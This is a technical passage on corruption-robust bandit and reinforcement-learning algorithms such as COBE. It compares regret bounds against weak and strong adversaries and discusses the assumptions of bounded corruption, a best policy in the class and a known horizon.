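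Bogunovic and colleagues achieve the C² bound with a more elaborate method, phased elimination. Their phases double in length, while the allowance for corruption starts large and halves with each phase. The adversary can therefore make the algorithm eliminate the best action only in one of the last phases. If that phase has m rounds, the best remaining action is worse by at most about C/m per round, and at most about Cm rounds are left, so the resulting regret is at most about C².

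At C = 300 and T = 10⁶, the C² term alone is 90,000, while a fixed budget of √T gives a bound of about 2,000, ignoring d and logarithms. He et al. also point out that their bound with a fixed budget is smaller and holds for a wider range of C. So against a strong adversary, adapting to C gains little over choosing a budget in advance, at least in the worst case.

The theorem also rules out a regret bound that is logarithmic on clean data and adds only a fixed power of C under corruption. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is a power of log T, its regret can rise to order T at a corruption level that is also only a power of log T. Any fixed power of that corruption level is still a power of log T, so the bound would be too small. Against a weak adversary, G-COBE can have both logarithmic regret and an additive C term.

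These worst cases also occur with standard algorithms. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, note that bandit algorithms with optimal regret can fail completely under attack. Their algorithm has sublinear regret against an omniscient attacker and needs no information about the attack budget. By the theorem above, its regret can be sublinear only while C stays below the order of its clean regret divided by d.

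### Why COBE must hide its choice

COBE has regret of order √T + C^a for every C^a, without knowing C^a. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because COBE's guarantee is against a weak adversary. In the proof of He and colleagues, corruption counts only when the learner plays action 2. Against a learner that randomises, a weak adversary would have to plan to corrupt action 2 in every round in which the learner might play it, and C^a includes all of this planned corruption. Over a million rounds, it could total up to 250,000 units.

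Suppose two copies of the upper-confidence rule run on the two arms with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. Each copy adds 1,000/n to an arm's upper bound, where n is the number of times that copy has pulled the arm. In each round, a random draw selects the fast copy with probability 63/64 and the slow copy with probability 1/64. If the adversary can't see the draw, the slow copy receives about 1/64 of the corruption, so its allowance of 1,000 covers total corruption of about 64,000.

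To mislead a copy, the adversary again sets the better arm's reward to 0 whenever that copy pulls it. In a run of a million rounds, the allowance raises the number of pulls this takes from the earlier 111 to 2,529. Either kind of adversary can easily mislead the fast copy because it plays nearly all the time. The slow copy is supposed to reveal the mistake by earning more.

A weak adversary can stop this only by planning about 64 corruptions for each one that reaches the slow copy, or about 162,000 in total. A strong adversary waits until the slow copy plays and needs only 2,529. It misleads both copies with 5,058 corrupted rounds in total. Both copies then earn about 0.5 per round, so COBE's test detects no difference. The learner loses about 298,000, whereas √T + C is about 6,000.

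The same split appears in results for linear bandits. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) lists a bound of d√T + d^{3/2}C for unknown C when the adversary doesn't see the current action, and a bound with an additional C² term when it does.

An adversary that sees the learner's action can sometimes infer which copy is playing even when the random number generator is hidden. In the example, the slow copy pulls the better arm after the fast copy has abandoned it, so the adversary can tell from the arm which copy is playing. Lykouris and colleagues motivate the corruption model with examples that include click fraud and patients who ignore prescriptions. In both cases the person can react to the learner's action, since someone who commits click fraud has usually seen the advertisement before clicking, and the patient knows what was prescribed. A weak adversary is more plausible when the corruption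 is fixed beforehand, as with a faulty sensor or an inexact model.

### The remaining premises

The other assumptions behind COBE and similar reductions are easier to relax.

**Bounded corruption.** COBE's budgets and regret bound contain c_max, so the corruption in a single episode must be bounded. Corrupted transitions meet this condition, because even a completely different next state changes a value between 0 and 1 by at most 1. Corrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large, but Wei and colleagues show how to limit their effect in linear contextual bandits. If the true average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has thin tails, a clean reward almost never falls outside an interval whose width is of order log(1/δ), so the learner can move any reward outside this interval to its nearest end. The learner needs to know the range of the true rewards, and a method like this would not work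 if the rewards had only a finite variance.

**A best policy in the class.** COBE requires a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every uncorrupted episode, whatever the starting state. The set of all policies of a tabular MDP always contains one, but a restricted class may not. Suppose there are two starting states and the class has only two policies, each of which earns 1 from one starting state and 0 from the other. A copy that uses the starting state to pick the right policy earns 1 in every episode, more than either policy earns on its own. Another copy may keep to one policy, have no regret against the better one, and still fail the test. If a slightly different model would have a best policy in the class, the learner can treat the difference as corruption, like any other modelling error.

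COBE needs to know the number of episodes T, which determines its first guess, its largest guess and the thresholds of its test. When T is unknown, the usual solution is to run the algorithm for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, starting afresh each time. The √T terms of these runs add up to at most about 3.4√T. Each corrupted episode falls into only one run, so the corruption terms still add up to order C. Terms that don't depend on T or C, such as S²A, are added once per run, or about 20 times in a million episodes. The failure probabilities also add up, so each run needs a smaller δ.

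COBE's guarantee requires a valid regret bound for the base algorithm. If the constants in that bound are larger than necessary, COBE's test is weaker but the guarantee still holds. If a designer replaces them with smaller constants from simulations, the guarantee is lost unless the smaller bound also holds under corruption, and simulating a few attacks cannot establish that.
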